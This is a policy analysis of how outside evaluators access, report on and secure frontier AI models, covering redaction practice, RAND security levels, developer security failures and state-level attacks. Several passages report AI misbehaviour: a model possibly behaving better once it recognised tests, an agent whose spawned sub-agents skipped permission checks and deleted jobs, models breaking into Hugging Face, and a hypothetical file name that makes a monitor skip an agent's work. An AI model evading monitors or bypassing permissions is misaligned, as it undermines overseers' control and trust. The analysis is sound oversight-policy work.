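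This right doesn't restore the missing evidence, and it helps only if the evaluator is willing to use it. An organization that hopes for broader access next year has a reason to soften its description of this year's limits. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027. An evaluator can reduce this pressure by agreeing, before work starts, on a list of facts it will always report, including every refused request.

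### Whether confidentiality has narrowed the scrutiny

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's November program falls far short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, as NPR reported. They object to its narrow scope and to its limits on talking to employees and reading Slack.

OpenAI says the program's assessments meet its White House commitments, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of September 12 in the announcement, which suggests to Mowshowitz that the company is retreating from it. Mowshowitz still welcomes the program because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

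On September 29, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, it accepted "scoped rules of access" and called the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

OpenAI has defended the program. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that the company is "giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and its spokesperson Gaby Raila added that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Altman said at a conference that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable".

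None of these replies gives security as the reason for the narrow scope, so the charge that OpenAI uses security as an excuse rests on indirect evidence. Some of the restrictions are sensible. Charnock and colleagues point out that internal messaging channels can mix safety discussions with personal information and unrelated business strategy. They also warn that records such as board minutes and incident reports may be subject to compelled disclosure in court once a developer shares them. Although the scope is narrow in other respects, METR can set its own priorities and decide which experiments to run within the training run it examines.

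Still, Anthropic's arrangement with METR weakens the case for limits as tight as OpenAI's. Anthropic has similar secrets to protect, and it gave six people employee-like access while keeping a right to redact their reports. A developer worried about leaks could likewise admit fewer people and let each of them see more. The arrangement is only a few weeks old, though, so nobody knows yet how well it protects Anthropic's secrets.

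An evaluator can judge a proposed restriction by asking what harm it prevents and whether a narrower rule would work as well. For example, a rule could let the evaluator search selected Slack channels but not read everyone's messages. Transluce's restriction on internal-only models does poorly on this test because it applies equally to a model's technical details and to a plain statement that the model deceived its testers.

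### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's firing of three members of its safety team around the start of October made the dispute over outside access more bitter. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak was METR's technical contact for its independent inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

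OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose specific reasons for the firings or link them to METR or the Hugging Face intrusion. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a company statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies".

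The link to METR comes from Korbak, who says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her over a different objection, that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it.

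In a joint letter on October 8, the three fired researchers denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety warnings, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

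Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't identified the information or who received it. Both accounts of Korbak's case could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the company approved. OpenAI didn't end its work with METR, one of the four assessors it announced in November. It gave the assessors narrower access than Altman had promised, but there is no evidence that the firings were the cause.

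The dispute matters to evaluators even if OpenAI was right, because employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less. Charnock and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", in which the developer promises not to take legal action against evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. This doesn't protect the developer's own employees. An agreement could protect them by listing what the evaluator's contact at the developer may share without further approval and naming someone who can quickly approve other disclosures. If the contact records what they share, both sides can check the record after a complaint.

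### How METR reports redactions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an evaluator can work with confidential material and still tell readers what has been redacted. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which assesses the risk that the model's own misbehavior could lead to a catastrophe. METR's review describes Anthropic's argument and the redactions planned for the public version.

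METR reviewed Anthropic's report as it stood on February 11 and on March 3, and published both reviews. An appendix describes how METR did the work and how the reviews differ. METR recommends the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally supplied it. METR also promised a new review if changes in the final public version affected its opinions. Readers can compare the two reviews to see whether a criticism disappeared after Anthropic revised the report.

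The arrangement left METR free to criticize. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but found several weak points in the reasoning. It thought the model might have behaved better because it recognized the tests, and it noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Since METR accepted the main conclusion, this case doesn't show what would happen if a review threatened a model's release.

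A November report, in which METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, was a harder test of the practice. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

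METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was accurate but did not show how close the estimate was to the threshold, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator that sees both versions should therefore check what the developer has removed and whether the remaining text gives a fair impression.

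METR published its main conclusion, but much of the evidence stayed secret. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Anthropic replied in White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information is "highly commercially sensitive" and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the full report. It accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

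Anthropic's agreement makes it less likely that the redactions hide a different conclusion. But a legislator who wants to know how strongly the evidence supports METR's conclusions still has to trust METR. A second reviewer, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could reduce that reliance by reading the full report and stating publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The institute already works with Anthropic on the security of Anthropic's models, so this would expose the company's secrets less than sending the report to a parliamentary committee.

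### Sorting a report passage by passage

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrowly defined right to redact, that evaluators keep editorial control, and that reports indicate whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. The method below is one way to apply these recommendations.

1. **Write the full version first.** Evaluators who leave things out while drafting have no complete record to compare with the published text. They should store the draft under the same protection as the most sensitive material in it.
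2. **Separate conclusions from evidence.** If they are in different passages, the developer can ask to remove a number without removing the finding it supports.
3. **Give each passage one of three labels.** These are *publishable*, *delayed until fixed* and *withheld*. A passage is publishable unless someone can name the harm that publication would cause.
4. **Send the draft to the developer with a deadline.** The developer should give a reason for each passage it wants to change, rather than return an edited report.
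5. **Replace what comes out.** A short note should tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it affects the conclusions.
6. **Test the public version.** A colleague who hasn't read the full draft can try to work out the missing facts from what remains. Staff should also delete the hidden text from the file, since a black box drawn over words in a PDF often leaves them readable underneath.

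Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* helps define the second label. Under the policy, Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. A flaw belongs in this category only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. The category includes the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as a universal jailbreak, which works against many kinds of refusal. Most problems with a model's behavior fall into a separate category, behavioral flaws.

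An evaluator should hold a passage back until a flaw is fixed only if a fix is possible, because otherwise the passage will never be published. If a jailbreak is dangerous and nobody knows how to stop it, the evaluator should publish the fact that it works and withhold the method.

**Example: six passages from a draft report**

Suppose an evaluator has finished a review of a developer's newest model and its monitoring. It might sort its passages like this:

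| Passage in the full draft | Label | What the public version contains |
|---|---|---|
| The model hid its mistakes from users in 14 of 200 tests | Publishable | The whole passage |
| The developer refused to provide records from one stage of training | Publishable | The whole passage |
| A certain file name makes the monitor skip an agent's work | Delayed until fixed | A statement that the evaluator found and reported a serious flaw in the monitoring |
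| A prompt gets the model to answer dangerous biology questions, and no fix is known | Withheld | A statement that the safeguards failed, and how many hours the evaluator needed to break them |
| The amount of computing power used in training | Withheld | A note that the developer removed training details |
| The planned release date of another product | Withheld | Nothing beyond the total number of removed passages, because the date has no bearing on the findings |

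The evaluator could then add a notice near the front of the report:

> We removed four passages from this version. One describes a security flaw that the developer is fixing, and we will publish that passage by February 9. Another contains a method for breaking safeguards. We removed the other two at the developer's request because they contain business information. Without the training details we removed, readers cannot check our estimate of how quickly the model improved. The other removals do not affect our conclusions.

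The notice has to be specific enough to be useful, but an attacker could learn where to look from a phrase such as "a flaw in how the monitor handles file names". If the developer and the evaluator disagree about a passage, the notice can record that too.

A delay needs an end date as well as a reason. The 90-day limit that security researchers often use is getting shorter. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic shortens its own limit to 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for others, in response to AI tools that find flaws faster. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown software flaws, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026).

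An evaluator could therefore propose 30 days for a serious flaw and treat 90 days as the maximum. In the example, the evaluator reported the monitoring flaw on January 10, so the 30 days end on February 9. A developer that gives other companies 30 days to fix their software will find it hard to argue that it needs much longer for its own. Changing a model's behavior can take longer than repairing a program because the developer may have to retrain the model, so the evaluator might reasonably allow more time for that.

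When publication is delayed so that a developer can fix a flaw, the delay should apply only to the passage about that flaw. Otherwise, the developer could postpone the whole report by fixing the flaw slowly, and a warning about a new model might appear only after millions of people had started using it.

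## Comparing evaluators' security with the developers' own

An evaluator that has to prove its security to a developer might ask how well the developer protects the same model. Anthropic has described its own security in unusual detail, and it doesn't claim it could stop an intelligence service determined to steal its models.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for this comparison comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND. The researchers, including Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. They estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, then matched a security level to each class.

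| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Hardware security keys for sensitive systems; outside security reviews; qualified staff available at all times |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An insider threat program; approval by several people for sensitive actions; two independent layers of security |
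| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage for weights; limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Everything in SL1 to SL4, and more |

The attackers in the SL4 row can each run such operations more than 100 times a year. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. The standard is written for AI data centers, so an evaluator could not apply it unchanged to its office.

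RAND offers the levels as guidance, not as a complete standard or compliance scheme. Its experts agreed less about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do, so the requirements for SL4 and SL5 are less certain than those for the lower levels.

### What the developers claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out which thieves the company is trying to stop. They include most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't include state programs that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing, or "sophisticated insiders", who have access to systems that process model weights or can request it.

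Anthropic calls this set of protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which should also stop disgruntled employees. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that frontier companies are broadly at SL3. If Anthropic's own account is right, that rating is a little too high, because ASL-3 isn't meant to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights.

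Anthropic kept the same limits in its August report. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company added that no frontier developer can currently stop the attackers it excludes.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, sets a higher target for the industry. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for developers whose models could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, or could dramatically speed up AI research. But Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this target on its own. For biological weapons, its firm plan is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For faster AI research, it plans ambitious research projects on how to stop the best-resourced attackers.

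Anthropic's test for faster research includes whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In a November 2026 review, four months after this version of the policy took effect, METR put one of the company's indicators at a speed-up of 1.97. If that indicator measures the same thing as the policy's test, Anthropic is very close to the point at which it recommends SL4 for everyone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability, even if the company never releases it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described stronger encryption and protection for weights, and a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Neither that post nor its follow-up, *Pacing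 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), names the class of attacker the controls should stop, so readers can't use them to place OpenAI on RAND's scale.

Other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, also have frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 in August 2025. Their security targets may be higher or lower than Anthropic's, so an evaluator working with one of these companies should check its current framework.

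### How Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their security in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the company's existing controls weren't built for. The team made stronger defenses a company-wide goal, to take priority over research where necessary.

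Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Standing access is always on, so a thief who takes over an account that has it can use it immediately. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so an intruder who finds the weights still needs an approved route to get them out. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, and the company retired some old configurations and shared services.

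Anthropic's hardening is better documented than any other developer's, but the description comes from Anthropic itself. It leaves out how many accounts lost access, how many still have it, and whether outsiders tested the result. Few evaluators could attempt anything similar. The 150 engineers were about five times METR's entire staff in 2025.

OpenAI made its changes after its models had broken into Hugging Face. It now requires stronger sandboxes for any code a model writes, and it has designed its network so that no single compromised program can open a path to the internet. Like Anthropic, it has reduced standing privileges. It is also investing in using its own models to attack these barriers continuously.

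When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The system looks for misbehaving models more than for human intruders, but blocking a model's route to the internet also stops a thief from using that route.

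### The controls side by side

The table compares published controls at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. TechInformed is the source for OpenAI's limits on outgoing traffic. "Unknown" means the sources used here don't describe the control, though the organization may well have it.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Hardware security keys; privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Fewer standing privileges; login method unknown | FIDO2 only |
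| Devices | Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights; allowlist of programs | Unknown | Approved devices for most services; allowlist of programs |
| Network | Outgoing traffic blocked by default; caps on data transfer; sensitive systems separated | Riskier work isolated from the internet; limits on outgoing traffic | VPN, private addresses and a token check on every request |
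| Monitoring | Central logs with automatic detection of anomalies; partial monitoring of AI agents | Several stages of monitoring for models; collection of security logs still improving | Central logs; unresolved alerts escalated after 12 hours |
| Staff checks and training | Unknown | Unknown | Background and reference checks; one-to-one confidentiality training |
| Outside testing | METR spent three weeks attacking the agent monitoring; outside tests of weight security unknown | Unknown | Tests and audits at least once a year; SOC 2 Type I |
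| Insider program | A second employee must approve access to weights; wider program unknown | Unknown | Only a project's researchers see its transcripts; wider program unknown |

METR's ordinary office security looks much like Anthropic's. Both use hardware keys, approved devices, central logs and a list of permitted programs. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts the list of permitted programs as an SL4 measure, but having one doesn't put either organization at SL4, because each level also requires everything in the levels below. METR may not have met all of SL2 in early 2026, because its alerts could wait 12 hours and RAND expects qualified security staff to be available at all times from SL2 up.

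The table can't show which organization is more secure, because a documented control can still fail in use. METR's monitoring, for example, took three weeks to reveal the theft of its key. Anthropic lists ten controls for protecting weights, but in the August report it redacted its caveats on six of them, and readers can't tell which six.

The biggest differences are in controls that make sense only for an organization that holds weights.

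**Example: a cap on outgoing data**

If a developer limited outgoing traffic from its most sensitive systems to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about 18.5 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing.

At the same speed, a thief could copy 10,000 transcripts of 100 kilobytes each in about 13 minutes, and an API key in far less than a second.

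An evaluator would gain little from copying this control. It can protect itself better by limiting who may read the transcripts and making sure somebody can cancel a stolen key quickly.

### Where the developers fall short

Developers have also had failures that they would probably criticize in an evaluator. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors created significant risks with that model, but it called its standard of rigor "insufficient for more capable future models".

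In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed weights or customer data. Reporters may have described the same incident that month, although their account mentioned a contractor's credentials rather than a platform flaw.

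In a second failure, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models for almost a year, until April 2026, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. They made about 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and the blogger's commentary. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. No weights were at risk, but the company did not notice for eleven months that an important control was missing.

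Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents has gaps as well. One employee, whose AI use the company didn't log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped their permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out from the deletions rather than from an alert. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

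Critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets the security standard it set for itself. In May 2025, the month it first released a model under ASL-3, Anthropic changed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it must protect against. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

The dispute is about who counts as an insider. Anthropic's models run in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of those companies' staff can physically reach the machines. One critic argued that these people are outsiders, so Anthropic's standard requires protection against them. The critic also argued that Anthropic probably can't provide that protection. A skilled team with unlimited access to a server has many ways to read what is on it. If these people count as insiders, the standard's exclusion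 for insiders could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, by the critic's estimate, when most readers would have assumed 50 to 100.

Anthropic staff replied that they believed the company met its standard, even against cloud employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. Another reply pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that its own employees can't read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that design. This is good evidence about Amazon's servers, but not about every data center Anthropic uses. Without an independent test of the others, outsiders can't tell who is right.

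Anthropic has since made its commitments easier to keep. Before February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Even if that is true, the change leaves Anthropic's best models with less protection than its own policy recommends for the most dangerous capabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the theft of Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, would be extremely bad, and that Anthropic still leaves theft by states out of scope.

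OpenAI also found that much of its work fell short of its new requirements. On August 18, a significant number of its Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Stopping the work was expensive, so doing it is better evidence of a serious standard than a written promise.

### Should evaluators match the developers?

One argument for holding evaluators to a lower security standard than developers is that a developer can cancel an evaluator's access key if it is stolen, but can't recall stolen model weights. Thieves could also run the weights cheaply. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

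RAND also designed its levels to prevent the theft of weights, and it left the misuse of legitimate APIs out of its study. An evaluator that has only an API key would gain nothing from isolated weight storage. Requiring such evaluators to reach SL4 would not make any weights safer, and it could force a small nonprofit to stop testing models.

The argument for equal security is that an attacker will take the easiest route to a model. A criminal who needs help with one cyberattack doesn't need a permanent copy of the model. If the developer has strong defenses and the evaluator has weak ones, the criminal will go after the evaluator's key. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview in April used a flaw in a platform used by Anthropic's suppliers and didn't need access to the weights.

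RAND supports part of this argument. Its list of attack methods includes targeting suppliers that hold sensitive information and exploiting alternative, less secure ways of logging in. At SL3, it requires supply chain security to be "commensurate with the organization's security". An evaluator isn't an ordinary supplier, but a thief could steal sensitive information from either.

Better protection for weights could make evaluators more attractive targets. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects thieves to become more interested in weights as it closes other ways of extracting a model's abilities. By the same reasoning, thieves should become more interested in evaluators' keys and transcripts as weights become harder to steal.

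Attackers tend to take the easiest route, which is a strong reason to protect evaluators' keys, but evaluators may not be the weakest point. METR had about 30 staff in 2025, while some 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic's models without one of the main filters. A developer that demands strict security from evaluators but lets other suppliers do their own vetting would leave attackers an easier route.

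The fairest way to compare evaluators' security with developers' is to check whether each asset gets the same protection from whoever holds it. A secret is just as valuable on an evaluator's server as on a developer's, but an evaluator shouldn't have to pay for controls on assets it doesn't hold.

| Asset | Who usually holds it | Fair standard for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer and its cloud providers | None, unless the evaluator receives a copy; then the developer's own standard |
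| Access to an unreleased or unfiltered model | Developer's staff and evaluators | At least as hard to misuse as an employee's access to the same model |
| Transcripts with raw reasoning | Both | The same protection as the developer's own copies |
| Training methods and other business secrets | Developer, and some evaluators | The same limits on who may know them |
| Private test questions | Evaluator | The evaluator's choice |

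By this standard, evaluators need the most improvement in how they store transcripts. Anthropic summarizes its models' reasoning for customers to make distillation harder, but evaluators often hold the full reasoning. Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make another model measurably better at high-risk tasks. An evaluator that runs thousands of tests before each release could easily store that many. A thief who copied them would get the full reasoning without sending the developer any requests.

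Training methods are harder to protect with technology. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has a separate five-level scale for this kind of knowledge, because people can pass it on in a short conversation or pick it up from a glance at a screen. An evaluator should therefore restrict who learns each secret as tightly as the developer does.

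## Whether a small evaluator can withstand a state-level attacker

A small evaluator probably can't keep out an intelligence service that has made it a priority. Anthropic, which has far more money and staff, doesn't claim that it could either. But an evaluator can limit what an intruder finds and how long the intruder goes unnoticed.

Hurel and colleagues list exploitation by state-sponsored groups among the risks of outside testing that "remain poorly mapped". The hackers who probed METR in May 2026 seemed to want money. A web search found no confirmed case of a state breaking into an AI evaluator. The closest evidence comes from attacks on think tanks, nonprofits and security researchers.

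### What a state can do that most criminals can't

Most criminals give up on a target that costs more to attack than it is worth, but an intelligence service may want one particular set of files and can keep funding the attack until it gets them.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists. Installing updates quickly doesn't protect an evaluator from it, even within the three days that METR's policy allows for critical updates. Some companies sell governments attacks built on zero-days. In September 2023, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that one of these attacks had put Pegasus spyware on the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil society organization in Washington. The owner didn't have to click on anything. Apple's Lockdown Mode, a free setting that disables some of the phone's features, would have blocked the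 attack.

A state can recruit or coerce an evaluator's staff. According to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain*, RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes bribes, extortion and insider threats. Criminals also pay bribes, but a state can threaten an employee's relatives or appeal to the employee's loyalty. In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which had paid for information about users who criticized its government.

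A state can also get its own person hired. In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains office workers to spot phishing, hired a programmer who was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 noticed only when his new laptop started to load malware.

**Tampering with suppliers.** In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organizations use to manage their networks. The updates reached about 18,000 customers, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*, and the hackers then went further into the networks of a much smaller number. Customers that installed updates promptly got the malicious code sooner.

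A state can break into a network and wait years before acting. Many of an evaluator's controls, such as keys that expire after three weeks, work best against attackers who act quickly.

### State operations against small organizations

These cases resemble what an evaluator might face. The 2024 case is the least certain, because nobody has shown publicly that a government directed it.

| Date | Target | Method | Outcome |
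|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | A US think tank | Backdoors, a flaw in its mail server and the SolarWinds update | Three break-ins; the hackers wanted particular people's emails |
| January 2021 (disclosed) | Security researchers | Fake colleagues, an infected code project and a malicious blog | Malware on several researchers' computers |
| September 2023 | A civil society group in Washington | A zero-day attack that needed no click | Spyware on one employee's phone; Apple repaired the flaws |
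| 2024 | US AI experts and OpenAI staff | Emails carrying malware, from supposed users who needed technical help | OpenAI reported that the attempt on its staff failed |

The think tank's experience is the most discouraging. In the first break-in, the hackers used several tools and backdoors to stay hidden for years, according to Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank*. Volexity, a security firm helping the think tank, removed them, but they came back through a flaw in the think tank's Microsoft mail server. After Volexity removed them again, they returned in July 2020 through the SolarWinds software.

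Longreads' *The untold story of the boldest supply chain hack ever* (2023), which excerpts an account by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes how the hackers had prepared for being caught. After Volexity removed them, they used, for the first time, a backdoor they had planted three years earlier.

Volexity also found that the hackers had got past the think tank's multifactor authentication by stealing a secret from the mail server, which let them forge proof that a user had passed the second check. Stronger keys for the staff wouldn't have prevented this, because the weakness was on the server.

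The US and British governments later attributed the SolarWinds operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The SVR's hackers often target think tanks and research institutes, according to MITRE's *APT29*. An evaluator is a research institute with unusually valuable files, so the SVR could plausibly target one.

SecurityWeek reported that the same group also stole hacking tools that FireEye, a much larger security company, used to test its clients' defenses. An evaluator's collection of working jailbreaks is a similar target. FireEye discovered the intrusion after an alert that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account, and even a small evaluator can set up such an alert.

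In the 2021 campaign, hackers whom Google linked to North Korea's government posed convincingly as security researchers online and asked real researchers to work with them on a software flaw. The shared project contained malware. Other victims were compromised when they visited the hackers' blog, even though their copies of Windows and Chrome were fully updated. Evaluators also collaborate with strangers and run other people's code, so they should open outside projects only on a machine that holds no keys or transcripts.

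These cases don't show how often states succeed, because organizations seldom publicize the attacks they stop and can't report the ones they never notice. The think tank also ran its own mail server, and an evaluator that uses a cloud email service would avoid that weakness.

### How AI changes the odds

AI is reducing the large advantage that states have had over criminals in skilled labor. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every completed run.

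The network in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had central login, encrypted internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators and malware detection software. The paper emphasizes that nobody had planted a way in. The models began on a machine with network access but no passwords for the company's systems. They had an objective but no further instructions, and they developed new techniques as they worked.

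*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The $600,000 of credits that a thief took from METR in March would pay for about 3,500 attempts at $168 each.

The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a customer of the public versions couldn't simply repeat it. One of Windows' stronger password protections was also off, for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had no cloud services, which most small evaluators rely on, and no security staff to respond to alerts.

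That last limit is less reassuring for a small evaluator, which may have nobody watching at night either.

**Example: a break-in that starts on Friday evening**

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run takes about 15.4 hours. If an attacker launched an AI agent against an evaluator's network at 6 p.m. on a Friday and it took that long, it would finish at about 9:24 a.m. on Saturday.

The evaluator's monitoring raises an alert shortly after the intrusion starts, but it calls a person only if nobody has dealt with the alert after 12 hours, as METR's system did in early 2026. The call comes at about 6 a.m., which leaves less than three and a half hours to find and remove the intruder. If the system called someone within 15 minutes, the defender would have most of the night to do this.

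Tests by the US government also suggest that how defenders respond matters. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had its own hackers attack two critical infrastructure organizations, and they gained deep control of both networks. Only one of the security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). AISI hasn't yet measured how its results would change with skilled defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue that such tests are now necessary despite the expense, because simpler ones have become too easy for AI agents.

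AI is also getting better at finding zero-days, which could make them available to attackers who can't afford to buy them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, so the best human specialists may still have an advantage there.

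Safeguards on the leading models delay criminals only until a similar model is available without them, and stealing an evaluator's key to a model without safeguards removes that delay. Models with downloadable weights have matched the hacking performance that closed models reached four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. UK AISI, which made the measurements, had found gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025. It cautions that downloadable models may not catch up as quickly with the larger jumps that began in April 2026.

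### What good practice would have stopped

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more hopeful on November 24, 2026. It had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, but the agents exploited familiar weaknesses. The agency concluded that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

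According to an FBI warning, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, one of the tools involved. A state will often try easy methods first, so an evaluator that has fixed ordinary weaknesses will stop some state attacks too. The NCSC's example of a forgotten key that attackers can now find in minutes resembles what happened to METR in March.

The finding covers only attacks that the NCSC knew about. The NCSC also described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that future ones might not be. A careful operation like the one at the think tank could go on for years without the agency learning of it. The phrase "nearly everything" therefore shouldn't reassure an evaluator that has a specific reason to expect a state to target it.

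The NCSC expects AI to favor attackers for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's senior technical officials, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Attackers lose little if their agent fails a hundred times, but a defender's agent can stop everyone's work by shutting down the wrong system.

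### The risk from having many evaluators

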